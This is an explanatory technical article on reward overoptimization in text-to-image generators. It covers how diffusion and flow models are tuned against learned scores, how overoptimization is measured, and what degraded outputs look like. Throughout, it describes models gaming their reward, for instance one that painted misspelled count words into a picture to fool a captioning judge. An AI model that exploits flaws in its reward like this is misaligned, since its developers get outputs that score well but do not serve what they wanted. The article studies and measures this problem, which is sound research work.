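# Reward overoptimization in image, video and audio generators

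## How image generators are tuned against a score

Reward overoptimization happens when engineers train a generative model to raise a numerical score and continue after the score has stopped tracking what people want from the outputs. In image, video and audio generation, the score usually comes from a second neural network, such as one that predicts how attractive people will find a picture or one that checks a picture against its text prompt. The score keeps rising while the pictures turn garish, objects warp, or every prompt starts to produce much the same composition.

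Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) report an early case in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, to match its prompts more closely. In place of human raters, they used LLaVA, a model that takes in images and text and replies in text. LLaVA described each picture, a language metric compared the description with the prompt, and the similarity was the reward. Some of the prompts asked for a given number of animals. The tuned generator painted words into the picture instead of drawing the right number. One sample has "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. LLaVA's output followed the lettering, so the picture was rewarded as if it showed the six turtles requested.

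Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, saw a plainer case of overoptimization. Their score was the similarity between a picture and its prompt as computed by CLIP, a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. On the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", the score went up as intended, but after many training steps the images had got worse.

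### From noise to picture

Most of the generators at issue are diffusion models. To train one, engineers take an existing image $x_0$, mix in random noise in varying amounts, and fit a network to predict the noise they added. Sampling runs the other way. It starts from pure noise $x_T$ and applies the network $T$ times, removing a little noise each time, until a clean image $x_0$ remains. Each application is a denoising step, and both Black's group and Clark's used 50 of them. In the most common samplers a step is a random draw from a Gaussian distribution:

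$$p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=\mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t),\ \sigma_t^2 I\big)$$

The network, with weights $\theta$, computes the mean $\mu_\theta$, and a fixed schedule sets the spread $\sigma_t$. Other samplers add no noise after the initial draw, so the starting noise and the prompt fully determine the image.

The symbol $c$ stands for the text prompt. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, which the denoising network receives at every step. Samplers usually strengthen the prompt's influence with classifier-free guidance, which computes one prediction with the prompt and one without, then exaggerates the difference between them. This pushes images away from the training distribution even before any reward is used.

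Stable Diffusion denoises a latent, an array of numbers smaller than the image, rather than the pixels themselves. A separate decoder then expands the finished latent into an image, which reward models score. Both groups froze the text encoder and the decoder and trained only the denoising network, so any faults that training introduced are in that network.

Newer generators mostly use flow matching. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, give the version that current image and video models share. Take a data sample $x_0$ and a noise sample $x_1$, and draw a straight line between them:

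$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,x_1,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

The velocity along this line is $x_1-x_0$, and a network $v_\theta(x_t,t)$ is trained to predict it. To make a picture, the sampler starts from noise and follows the predicted velocity back to $t=0$ in a few dozen steps. Diffusion samplers can be random or deterministic, but a flow sampler is deterministic by default, so the same starting noise always produces the same picture. Reinforcement learning depends on trying variations, so Liu and colleagues had to add randomness to the sampling path before they could use reinforcement learning.

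Autoregressive image generators such as Janus-Pro do not denoise. They produce discrete tokens, which are codes from a fixed vocabulary, one after another, much as a language model produces words, and a decoder turns the codes into pixels. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) reports oversaturated colours and warped objects in experiments on Janus-Pro too. Denoising may therefore affect these defects, but it cannot fully explain them.

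### Where the score comes from

A reward model takes a finished picture, usually together with its prompt, and returns one number, $r(x_0,c)$. Four kinds are common.

An aesthetic predictor rates an image's beauty without using the prompt. Most papers use the one from the open-data organisation LAION, a small network on top of CLIP features, fitted to 176,000 human ratings on a scale of 1 to 10. A preference model takes both the image and the prompt, and is trained on people's choices between pairs of images to give the chosen image the higher score. PickScore and HPSv2 are CLIP models adapted in this way, while ImageReward builds on BLIP, a different image-and-text encoder.

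An object detector takes the picture and a list of object names and returns boxes with confidence scores, which a simple rule converts into a reward. For counting prompts, Liu and colleagues used $1-|N_{\text{gen}}-N_{\text{ref}}|/N_{\text{ref}}$, where $N_{\text{gen}}$ is the number of objects found and $N_{\text{ref}}$ the number requested, so three dogs in response to a request for four get a reward of 0.75. A vision-language judge takes the picture and a question or grading instruction. It may output a score or a sentence, and the reward is often the probability it assigns to the answer "yes".

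Even before a generator is trained against them, such scores track human judgement only roughly. In *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) collected three human labels for each of 27,500 generated images, marking whether the image matched its prompt. They measured how well each reward model separated good images from bad ones for a given prompt, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On prompts that specify a number of objects, CLIP reached 0.595, ImageReward 0.657 and PickScore 0.731. PickScore did better on prompts that combine two objects, at 0.785.

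### The objective

Training adjusts the generator's weights to make the average reward as large as possible:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p(c),\ x_0\sim p_\theta(x_0\mid c)}\big[\,r(x_0,c)\,\big]$$

In words: draw a prompt, let the generator make a picture, score the picture, and average over many such draws.

There are two main ways to increase $J$. Reward backpropagation computes the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel and carries it back through the decoder and the denoising steps to the generator's weights, so the reward model must be differentiable. Policy-gradient fine-tuning makes the denoising steps that led to high-scoring images more likely. It needs only the score, so it works even when the reward comes from a program with no usable gradient, such as one that measures file size.

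The objective $J$ contains no term for variety. If one picture of a wolf scores higher than every other, a generator that fully maximizes $J$ produces that picture every time somebody asks for a wolf. Even a flawless reward model would not change this unless its score depended on the other pictures in the batch.

The usual counterweight is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the generator as it was before reward fine-tuning. The penalty is a KL divergence:

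$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{x_0\sim p_\theta}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x_0\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_0\mid c)}\right]$$

The KL divergence of the tuned generator from the reference model is the average, over pictures the tuned generator makes, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each picture is under the tuned generator than under the reference model. It is zero when the two models produce the same distribution of pictures, and large when the tuned generator often makes pictures that the reference model would rarely make.

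*Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) states the penalized objective, expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, for diffusion and flow models alike. Its exact maximizer has a simple form:

$$p^*(x_0\mid c)\ \propto\ p_{\text{ref}}(x_0\mid c)\,\exp\big(r(x_0,c)/\beta\big)$$

Two pictures with equal scores keep the relative odds they had under the reference model. If one picture scores $\beta$ higher than another, its odds relative to the other become about 2.7 times what they were. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the probability concentrates on the top-scoring pictures and the wolf problem returns. Real training runs only approximate this optimum, but the formula shows that a larger $\beta$ keeps the generator closer to the reference model, including its errors, and reduces the reward model's influence.

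### Proxy, gold measure and two kinds of failure

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write $r^*$ for the true objective, meaning what the developers want, which nobody can observe directly. They write $\tilde r$ for the *proxy reward*, the score that training raises as a stand-in for $r^*$. The proxy is misspecified whenever it ranks outputs differently from $r^*$.

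A misspecified proxy can still be useful early in training, when a higher score tends to go with a better output. Strong optimization then moves the generator towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score follows superficial features that used to accompany quality. Wang and colleagues present this as an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people make it a target.

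To detect the divergence, researchers need to check the proxy against a better measure, called a *gold measure*. The ideal gold measure is fresh human judgements of the tuned generator's pictures, but researchers often use another reward model that was not used in the training. This is called cross-reward evaluation.

Whether tuning has improved a generator also depends on what the gold measure is meant to assess. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion by reinforcement learning on their own recalibrated reward, and human evaluators found that the images matched the prompt much better but were of poorer quality. The researchers suspect that their labels caused this, because they had asked annotators to judge prompt agreement above all. The run would count as a success if the gold measure were prompt agreement, but as damage if it were image quality.

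*Overoptimization* is the stretch of training in which the average proxy reward, $P(k)$, rises while the average gold score, $G(k)$, falls, where $k$ is the number of training steps. This definition applies whatever the cause.

*Reward hacking* is a gain in proxy reward that comes from a flaw in the score, without the improvement the score was meant to measure. Because this definition depends on the cause of the gain, the turtle picture is reward hacking whether or not the gold curve was falling at the time.

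Most authors do not distinguish reward hacking from overoptimization. Hong and colleagues define reward hacking as optimization of an imperfect proxy that degrades performance on the true objective, and *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines it as scores that increase while humans judge the images to be worse. Both definitions combine the exploitation of a flawed score with the decline in quality that can follow. But hacking can occur without overoptimization, as the results of Hong and colleagues illustrate. After training on the preference model HPS, their generator produced duplicated limbs and bodies that merged into one another, and HPS did not reliably give such pictures lower scores. On WISE, a benchmark that grades consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics, the same kind of training raised the realism score from the untuned generator's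 0.3550 to 0.4515. By that measure, the generator exploited a flaw in HPS without being overoptimized, though WISE may have flaws of its own.

### Lower quality, lower diversity, different style

"The pictures got worse" can mean at least three things, and papers often lump them together.

A loss of quality can be seen in a single image. When Black and colleagues rewarded a generator for making images that were hard to compress, it eventually produced high-frequency noise with no recognizable content.

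Tuning an image generator against a score can make its pictures too similar, and a test that looks at pictures one at a time will miss this loss of diversity. When Clark and colleagues trained on an aesthetic predictor with 45 animal names as prompts, the pictures improved at first and then collapsed into very similar, high-scoring images. Liu and colleagues report that when they trained on PickScore without a KL penalty, visual diversity collapsed but image quality did not fall. However, they measured quality with automatic scores, and *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) reports that optimizing PickScore does tend to sacrifice image quality. The results may differ because the two groups measured quality differently.

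A change of style is harder to classify as harm, because that depends on what the user asked for. When Black and colleagues trained a generator on the aesthetic reward, its images changed from naturalistic photographs to artistic drawings. The highest-rated images in the predictor's training data were mostly artworks, so the drawings are roughly what the raters had scored highly. Clark and colleagues found a fairly clear case of harm. After training on preference models, their generator sometimes returned richly detailed images even when the prompt called for a simple drawing.

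Style can also shift when no one has rewarded it. When Black and colleagues trained a generator on prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", nearly all the samples became more cartoon-like, although the reward concerned only how well each image matched its prompt. They guess that animals doing human chores may appear mostly as cartoons in the original training data, so the generator simply moved toward the style in which such scenes are common. Their other guess is that LLaVA may recognize simple cartoons more easily, which would make the cartoon look a mild reward hack. They did not test either explanation, and the images alone cannot show whether the shift is harmless or a hack.

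### From 2023 to 2026

The first attempts at reward tuning for diffusion models, in early 2023, were close to ordinary supervised training. According to Black and colleagues, Lee and colleagues generated a single batch of images, weighted them by reward and fine-tuned on the result. Later that year, ImageReward introduced ReFL, a training method that sent the reward model's gradient into the generator. Two policy-gradient methods, DPOK and DDPO, also appeared in 2023. DPOK mostly trained a separate model for each prompt and studied the KL penalty, while DDPO, by Black and colleagues, trained on up to 398 prompts at once. Clark and colleagues then introduced DRaFT, which backpropagates the reward through the sampling process.

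Overoptimization was already a problem in that first year. Black and colleagues wrote that no general-purpose method existed for preventing it, and for their qualitative results they hand-picked the last checkpoint before each model began to deteriorate. Direct preference optimization, a parallel line of work, trains on the preference pairs themselves, without a separate reward model.

In 2025 researchers adopted group-relative reinforcement learning, a method from language models that scores each sample against others generated for the same prompt. Liu and colleagues applied it to flow-matching models with Flow-GRPO. They raised the accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, a test of object counts, colours and positions, from 63% to 95%, and reported very little reward hacking. DanceGRPO, from the same year, used a preference model together with CLIP, and T2I-R1 combined a preference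 model, a detector and two question-answering or alignment scorers. One later variant, *OP-GRPO* (2026), reuses samples from earlier versions of the generator to save computation. By October 2026, *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had presented the group-relative procedure as a generic recipe.

This formulation has remained in use as the algorithms have changed. *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes alignment with human preferences as most commonly done by maximizing an external model's score on the final image. *PAST* (August 2026) still describes reward hacking in text-to-image training as an unresolved problem, and lists structural distortion, lost detail and uniform patterns among its effects.

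## How overoptimization is measured

To find overoptimization in a training run, researchers need a gold score $G(k)$ for every checkpoint $k$ (a saved copy of the generator). The training run already computes the proxy score, but the gold score takes more work because each checkpoint makes new pictures that old ratings don't cover. A program can check the pictures for a few prompts, such as a request for four dogs, but for a prompt like "a gloomy harbour in watercolour", researchers need people's opinions or some substitute for them.

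Kim and colleagues' labels total 82,500 judgements, all on images from one untuned generator, Stable Diffusion v2.1. Rating ten checkpoints of a single run at that scale would take 825,000 judgements.

### Human ratings

Researchers who recruit raters therefore tend to use them on finished models. *ROCM* (2025), which presents a reward-tuning method for generators that need only a few denoising steps, had 10 participants judge 300 pairs of images, drawn from the best model for each reward and from a rival method. Such a test can show which tuned generator people prefer, but not the training step at which a run went wrong, because it gives only one point on each curve.

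The questions raters are asked also matter. In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), raters chose which image matched the prompt better, especially any text it was supposed to contain, and separately chose which looked better overall. A single question about preference could miss the outcome Kim and colleagues got from reinforcement learning, where prompt agreement improved but image quality fell. Every rater in the *Manifold Drift* test was one of the paper's authors and had an interest in the result, which weakens the test.

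*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a preference model trained on about 5 million pairwise human votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on pictures from more than 100 generators. But the developers used these votes to build a reward model, which becomes another proxy once a generator trains against it. They also added a separate penalty for reward hacking they had observed, which suggests they did not consider the learned preference score safe to maximize alone.

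### How accurate the scorers are before tuning

When people cannot rate every checkpoint, another reward model can be used to rate them. TIA2, the benchmark that Kim and colleagues built from their labels, gives some idea of how reliable such a model is. Of its 550 prompts, 150 ask for one to six of the same object, 300 combine two different objects, and 100 come from existing prompt collections. Each prompt has 50 images. An image counts as good if at least two of its three annotators said it matched the prompt, and about 42% of the images passed.

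The main statistic is AUROC, the probability that a scorer ranks a randomly chosen good picture above a randomly chosen bad one for the same prompt. Kim and colleagues also computed average precision over each prompt's five highest-scoring pictures, which is high when those five are good.

| Scorer | AUROC, counting | Top-five precision, counting | AUROC, two objects | AUROC, collected prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
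| CLIP | 0.595 | 0.622 | 0.717 | 0.671 |
| ImageReward | 0.657 | 0.611 | 0.774 | 0.761 |
| PickScore | 0.731 | 0.711 | 0.785 | 0.747 |

On counting prompts, even PickScore puts the wrong picture first in about 27 of every 100 such pairs. The top-five column is arguably more important, because reward training pushes a generator towards pictures at the top of the ranking, and a scorer that is better overall may not be better there. On counting prompts, ImageReward beats CLIP across all 50 pictures but does slightly worse among the top five.

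Kim and colleagues applied some optimization pressure without training anything. They generated 16, 64 or 256 pictures for a prompt and kept the one with the highest score. When they scored with BLIP-2, an image-and-text model not trained on human preferences, the selected picture got worse as the pool grew. Pictures selected with ImageReward sometimes showed objects that were only partly visible. Every picture came from the untuned generator, so the scorer must have caused the decline, not damage to the generator's weights.

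TIA2 contains no pictures from tuned generators, which is a large gap for measuring overoptimization. Its figures describe how well scorers do on ordinary output, and the proxy's accuracy probably drops once tuning makes the output less like that.

### Cross-reward evaluation

Researchers most often monitor a run with a second reward model:

1. Choose a reward model A to train on and a reward model B to hold out.
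2. Fine-tune the generator on A and save checkpoints along the way.
3. At each checkpoint, generate pictures for a fixed set of prompts and compute the average A score and the average B score.
4. Plot B against A, with one point per checkpoint.

While the curve climbs, gains on A bring gains on B. Where it flattens, further gains on A bring no improvement measurable by B. If the curve turns down while A is still rising, the run meets the definition of overoptimization, with B as the gold measure.

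Clark and colleagues used this check in 2023 as what they called an approximate measure of over-optimization. They trained on HPSv2, scored the results with PickScore, and used the comparison to choose between ways of limiting over-optimization. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) turned the check into a formal metric, cross-reward generalization, in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*. They trained on the aesthetic predictor and tested with ImageReward, trained on HPSv2 and tested with PickScore, and trained on PickScore and tested with HPSv2. They also repeated the aesthetic test on animals missing from the training prompts.

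Plotting B against A, instead of against training steps, accounts for some methods learning faster than others. On a plot against steps, a faster method could look more harmful only because it had gained more reward by that step. Zhang and colleagues found that the policy-gradient method DDPO gained reward faster with 100 weight updates per epoch than with 2, but also overoptimized more. To account for differences in speed, they compared sample pictures from different methods only at roughly equal aesthetic scores, around 7. At that score, pictures from DDPO and from AlignProp, a reward-backpropagation method, had less varied styles, backgrounds and sunlight than pictures from their own method.

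Zhang and colleagues take either "a decline or slow rise" in B as the sign of overoptimization. Including a slow rise makes the criterion too broad, because a held-out score that is still rising gives no evidence that the pictures are getting worse. B can still be used to compare methods, since a method that reaches a higher B at the same A is probably exploiting A less.

The plot also works only if A keeps rising, which it may not. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports runs in which the proxy and PickScore, the held-out measure, rose together at first. Later PickScore stalled or fell, while the proxy levelled off or fluctuated strongly. In these experiments, the generator also began to add people the prompt had not mentioned. When A moves back and forth, the curve of B against A crosses back over itself, and a plot of both scores over time is easier to read.

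### A worked example

A table of HPSv2 scores from Clark and colleagues shows how much of a gain carries over from one reward model to another. Untuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 0.2695. After training on HPSv2 itself, it scores 0.3467. After training on PickScore, with the same set of prompts, it scores 0.2875. The share of the gain that carries over is

$$\frac{0.2875-0.2695}{0.3467-0.2695}=\frac{0.0180}{0.0772}\approx 0.23$$

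or about 23%. These figures are for DRaFT-1, the version that sends the reward gradient through only the last denoising step. For DRaFT-LV, a variant with less noisy gradients, the same calculation gives 21%.

The neighbouring row is labelled "Pick-a-Pic", the dataset behind PickScore, but Clark and colleagues trained this model on the HPSv2 reward and took only the prompts from Pick-a-Pic. It scored 0.3332, which keeps about 83% of the gain. Changing the prompts therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement, while changing the reward removed more than three quarters.

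PickScore training raised the HPSv2 score to 0.2875, which is higher than the score of any off-the-shelf generator in the table, including the newer SDXL Base 0.9 at 0.2773, so the 23% is not proof of damage. Clark and colleagues also describe the models trained on HPSv2 alone and on PickScore alone as overfit to their rewards, with less diversity and less photorealism. Part of the rise to 0.3467, the denominator of the 23%, is therefore probably reward hacking, and it would be undesirable for that part to carry over.

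The two scorers also reward different styles. In side-by-side samples, training on HPSv2 generally gave more colourful and less photorealistic pictures. That difference alone could produce a low ratio. The table also has only one checkpoint per run, so it doesn't show whether a generator's HPSv2 score was still climbing or had already peaked and begun to fall.

### Scorers that share their errors

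A rising held-out score can mislead too. Suppose that both scores are the sum of true quality $q$, an error $s$ that the two scorers share, and an error of their own:

$$A=q+s+a,\qquad B=q+s+b$$

During training, B changes by $\Delta B=\Delta q+\Delta s+\Delta b$. If the shared error $s$ grows by more than quality $q$ falls, and $b$ does not change, B rises while the pictures get worse. Real scores are not simple sums, but the choice of B still matters because cross-reward evaluation detects only the errors that A and B do not share.

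The reward models in the usual pairs have a lot in common. The check by Clark and colleagues and two of the three pairs in Zhang and colleagues use HPSv2 and PickScore, which are both fine-tuned versions of the same network, OpenCLIP-H. ImageReward is a more independent check because it is based on BLIP, though its training data and HPSv2's both draw on DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts users wrote for Stable Diffusion.

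*Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) also compares the scorers' training data and behavior. PickScore was trained on about 500,000 open-ended choices by users of a public website, and in practice it follows aesthetic appeal far more than fine details of the prompt. ImageReward was trained on about 137,000 expert rankings that covered prompt agreement, fidelity and harmlessness, so its score depends more on the prompt. If PickScore is the held-out measure, a generator that makes attractive pictures of the wrong thing may still score well.

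Scorers trained independently can still make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues show two images for the prompt "a book and a teddy bear", one that their annotators accepted and one that they rejected. CLIP, BLIP-2, ImageReward and PickScore all scored the rejected image higher, so adding more of these scorers to the first would have made the wrong answer look more certain. Kim and colleagues chose the example to illustrate disagreement with people, so it doesn't show how often all four fail together.

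Hong and colleagues trained against several kinds of reward model and found the same failure across them: images full of artifacts. Combining several rewards only partly reduced it. If many reward models fail to penalize a warped hand, a held-out model from the same group will probably fail to penalize it too.

Current papers vary in how seriously they take this. *Faster and Better Alignment for Flow Matching Models via Step-aware Advantages* (2026) trains on PickScore and CLIP similarity and calls HPSv2.1, ImageReward and UnifiedReward "out-of-domain" measures. The label fits HPSv2.1 poorly, because it is a revision of HPSv2, another CLIP model. UnifiedReward is a better choice, because it is a vision-language judge trained on both image and video preferences. *Manifold Drift* also holds out UnifiedReward, along with the newer preference model HPSv3 and the detector-based test GenEval. GenEval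 has flaws too, but they are unlikely to be the same as a preference model's.

Shared errors make a fall in B's score more informative than a rise. A rise may come from the shared errors alone, without any improvement in quality. If B's score falls even though the shared errors push both scores up, either quality has fallen or the pictures have lost features that B in particular rewards. People can tell which by looking at the samples.

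### Distance from real images, and from one another

Some measures do not score pictures one at a time. The best known is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which compares a set of generated images with a set of reference images. A pretrained image classifier turns every image into a feature vector. FID summarizes each set by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of its vectors and measures the distance between the two summaries:

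$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

The subscript $r$ stands for reference and $g$ for generated, and a lower FID is better. FID reacts both when a generator drifts into strange textures, which shifts the mean, and when its outputs become repetitive, which shrinks the covariance. It is therefore useful for detecting a problem but poor at identifying which one occurred.

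*Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward* (Jia, Nan and colleagues, 2024) used FID to monitor a generator that makes images in two denoising steps as it was tuned on ImageReward. The paper plots FID against ImageReward at checkpoints from 1,000 to 5,000 updates, both for its own method, LaSRO, and for competing methods. The reference images came from MJHQ-30K, a human-curated set. Jia and colleagues read the curves as a trade-off between fidelity and reward, with LaSRO consistently ahead of the other reinforcement learning methods.

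They then compared the methods using each one's lowest-FID checkpoint. ImageReward rose from 0.781 for the untuned generator to 0.998 with LaSRO, while the three other methods reached between 0.821 and 0.836. Choosing checkpoints this way keeps a method from scoring highest with degraded images, provided that FID starts to rise at about the point where people would object to the images. Jia and colleagues warn that FID does not always agree with human judgement, and they also inspected samples by eye when they set the learning rates.

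FID is computed without the prompt, so it doesn't penalize a beautiful picture of the wrong animal. It also depends on the reference set. When Black's group tuned a generator to score higher on an aesthetic predictor, its outputs shifted from photographs to drawings. FID would have worsened if measured against a set of photographs and improved if measured against a set of drawings.

To measure diversity directly, researchers can generate $n$ pictures for one prompt from different starting noise and average the distance between every pair:

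$$D(c)=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}d(x_i,x_j)$$

The distance $d$ can be the difference between pixels or LPIPS, which compares the features a neural network extracts from two images and better matches the differences people see. All $n$ pictures must share a prompt, because a batch with one wolf, one rabbit and one horse looks varied even if the generator draws the same wolf every time.

Clark and colleagues tried adding such a distance to the reward. To save computation, they paired each image in a batch with its counterpart in the reversed batch, which gives two pairs instead of six for a batch of four. Neither pixel distance nor LPIPS worked well. A large weight on LPIPS made the images differ more, but their aesthetic scores fell and they became overly stylized. A generator trained on a diversity measure can exploit it like any other score, so these measures are more reliable as checks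 kept out of the reward.

Diversity can also fall because a model makes fewer mistakes. Untuned Stable Diffusion drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly less than half the time, while a model that Clark and colleagues tuned on a mixture of rewards did so almost always. Some of the lost variety was therefore among wrong pictures. Measuring $D$ only over pictures that match the prompt would correct for this.

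### Experiments with a known gold reward

Language-model researchers can avoid the shortage of human ratings by using a reward model in place of human raters. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), this "gold-standard" model labels pairs of texts, the researchers train a proxy on those labels, and they then optimize a language model against the proxy. Because scoring any text with the gold model takes little effort, they can plot the true score throughout the run, and they know exactly what the proxy was supposed to imitate.

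The same experiment should be possible with images, and Jia and colleagues already built most of the setup for another purpose. Because they treated ImageReward as a black box that supplies no gradient, they trained a surrogate network to reproduce its rankings and tuned the generator against the surrogate. ImageReward is then the gold reward and the surrogate is the proxy. However, they kept retraining the surrogate on fresh samples from the generator. This made sense for their purpose, but it closes the gap between the two rewards that a study of overoptimization would measure. Freezing the surrogate and plotting both scores at every checkpoint would give the image version of the language-model curve.

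Such a curve would measure how far a proxy diverges from ImageReward, which has blind spots of its own. To relate the curve to human preferences, raters would need to judge images from every checkpoint of a run that also records the proxy, the held-out scores and FID. A few hundred comparisons per checkpoint would be enough to show whether the held-out scores start to fall before or after human ratings do.

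## What overoptimized images look like

The defects in overoptimized images often depend on the reward. Optimizing for a preference model's score tends to produce garish colours and stock styles, while optimizing for an object detector's score tends to produce bare scenes with the requested objects in the middle. Malformed bodies and objects appear with both.

### Colour, light and detail

A colour cast is the easiest symptom to spot. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) links HPSv2 to reddish tones, PickScore to purple tones, and ImageReward to overexposed areas. *DeRaDiff* (2026) treats drastic shifts in contrast, vibrancy and colour as the signature of reward hacking. It measures them by the FID between images from a hacked model and an unhacked one, although FID is not specific to colour.

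How bad the colours get also depends on the generator. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) studied inpainting models, which fill in a missing part of a picture. HPSv2 favoured bright light, complex compositions and vivid colours, while PickScore favoured dim light, simple compositions and muted colours. Training on HPSv2 made BrushNet's already vibrant pictures too bright and unnaturally vivid, but it improved the plain pictures made by FLUX.1 Fill. In *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), the difference between the two rewards also varied. The colour score was 81.3 after HPSv2 training and 70.6 after PickScore training in one case, but 71.0 and 69.8 in another.

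Shen and colleagues cite earlier findings that reward models favour smooth images with little detail, whereas HPSv2 favoured rich detail in the inpainting experiments. The same picture can show both tendencies, because a crowded composition can still have waxy skin and no surface texture.

Shen and colleagues also collected human ratings of such images. They tuned FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator from Black Forest Labs, on HPSv2.1 with several methods. Ten trained annotators and three experts then rated pictures for 500 prompts. Tuning with DanceGRPO raised the average ImageReward score from 1.115 to 1.218 and an aesthetic predictor's score from 5.867 to 6.022. But the share of pictures rated excellent for realism fell from 8.2% to 5.3%, and the share rated excellent overall fell from 5.3% to 3.7%. With DRaFT-LV, trained on the same reward, the share rated excellent for realism was about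 the same as before tuning, at 8.3%. The ratings were collected to compare these methods with the researchers' own, but they are still a rare case of human ratings falling while automatic scores rose.

### Stock styles and empty backgrounds

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) describes a similar split between rewards. Generators trained with preference models as rewards produced recurring styles, colours and visual templates. The damage was usually worse with rewards that check facts about the picture. Generators trained on GenEval alone often drew the right objects but simplified or omitted the background, and repeated the same structures from picture to picture.

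This could happen very early in training, and it coexisted with excellent scores. Their tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium went from 0.2013 to 0.9758 on GenEval, which checks the requested objects, so a missing background doesn't lower the score. They ran the model without classifier-free guidance, which probably explains why it started so far below the 0.63 that Liu and colleagues reported.

A reward can empty the background even if it doesn't use a detector. When Black and colleagues rewarded small JPEG files, the generator removed backgrounds and smoothed the rest of the image. *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking* (2025) shows blank backgrounds under this reward with three training methods, so the cause is more likely the reward than any one method.

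Some rewards lead generators to add content the prompt didn't request. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, the generator added people because the reward model tended to score pictures with people higher. The same generator drifted towards anime and illustration unless the prompt asked for a realistic or photographic picture.

### Texture without content

Repetitive fine texture is another warning sign. In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward and found that two reward-backpropagation methods, ReFL and DRaFT, often produced over-detailed images with high-frequency noise. ReFL had the highest ImageReward score of the five methods compared (1.290) but came fourth in human preference. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) also reports repetitive structures and over-amplified local patterns from reward backpropagation,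 and attributes them to using one reward signal across all denoising steps.

Policy-gradient training can also produce texture artifacts. In *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026), Flow-GRPO improved slowly for about 500 epochs, then began to produce grid-like noise and random changes of style. These faults affected almost all prompts at once, but they came and went, and artifacts present at epoch 830 had disappeared by epoch 835. A researcher who inspects only one late checkpoint could therefore miss the problem.

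Black and colleagues reversed the small-file reward, so that larger files scored higher. They asked for pictures of 398 kinds of animal, all 512 by 512 pixels, compressed each one as a JPEG, and used the file size as the reward. JPEG compression stores smooth areas in few bytes but needs many for irregular fine detail, so the generator learned to add high-frequency noise and sharp edges. With more training, the animals vanished and only noise remained.

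The reward didn't use a learned model, so a neural network's mistake can't explain the result. The score correctly measured that the noise is hard to compress, but nothing in the reward required an animal. The run is overoptimization for anyone who still wanted animals, but calling it reward hacking is a stretch because the score worked as designed.

### Malformed objects under every reward

Hong and colleagues found the same symptom whichever reward they used. They trained Janus-Pro-1B separately on four rewards: HPS, Grounding DINO, ORM, and HPS combined with Grounding DINO. Grounding DINO is a detector that finds objects named in a text, and ORM is a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. Each run lasted three epochs, or about 3,000 steps, and the researchers tracked eight automatic scores.

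Training on HPS raised the HPS and aesthetic scores but lowered scores for correct objects and agreement with the prompt. Colours became oversaturated. The scores began to collapse shortly after step 1,200, so the researchers plotted only the earlier part of the run. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM had roughly the reverse effect. Each raised its own score but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA (a measure of image quality). The scenes became simpler, with the objects at the centre. The combined reward gave steadier gains, but its images were still saturated and unrealistic.

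All four runs produced structural artifacts, meaning visible faults in shapes. Tennis rackets bent in impossible ways, limbs appeared twice, outlines of objects overlapped, and one human body merged with a bear's head.

Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images to test whether reward models penalize such faults. The two images in each pair share a prompt, and people labelled one as clean and the other as containing artifacts. A reward model gets 1 point for scoring the clean image higher, half a point for a tie and 0 for scoring the flawed image higher. Its accuracy is the average of these points over all pairs.

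| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

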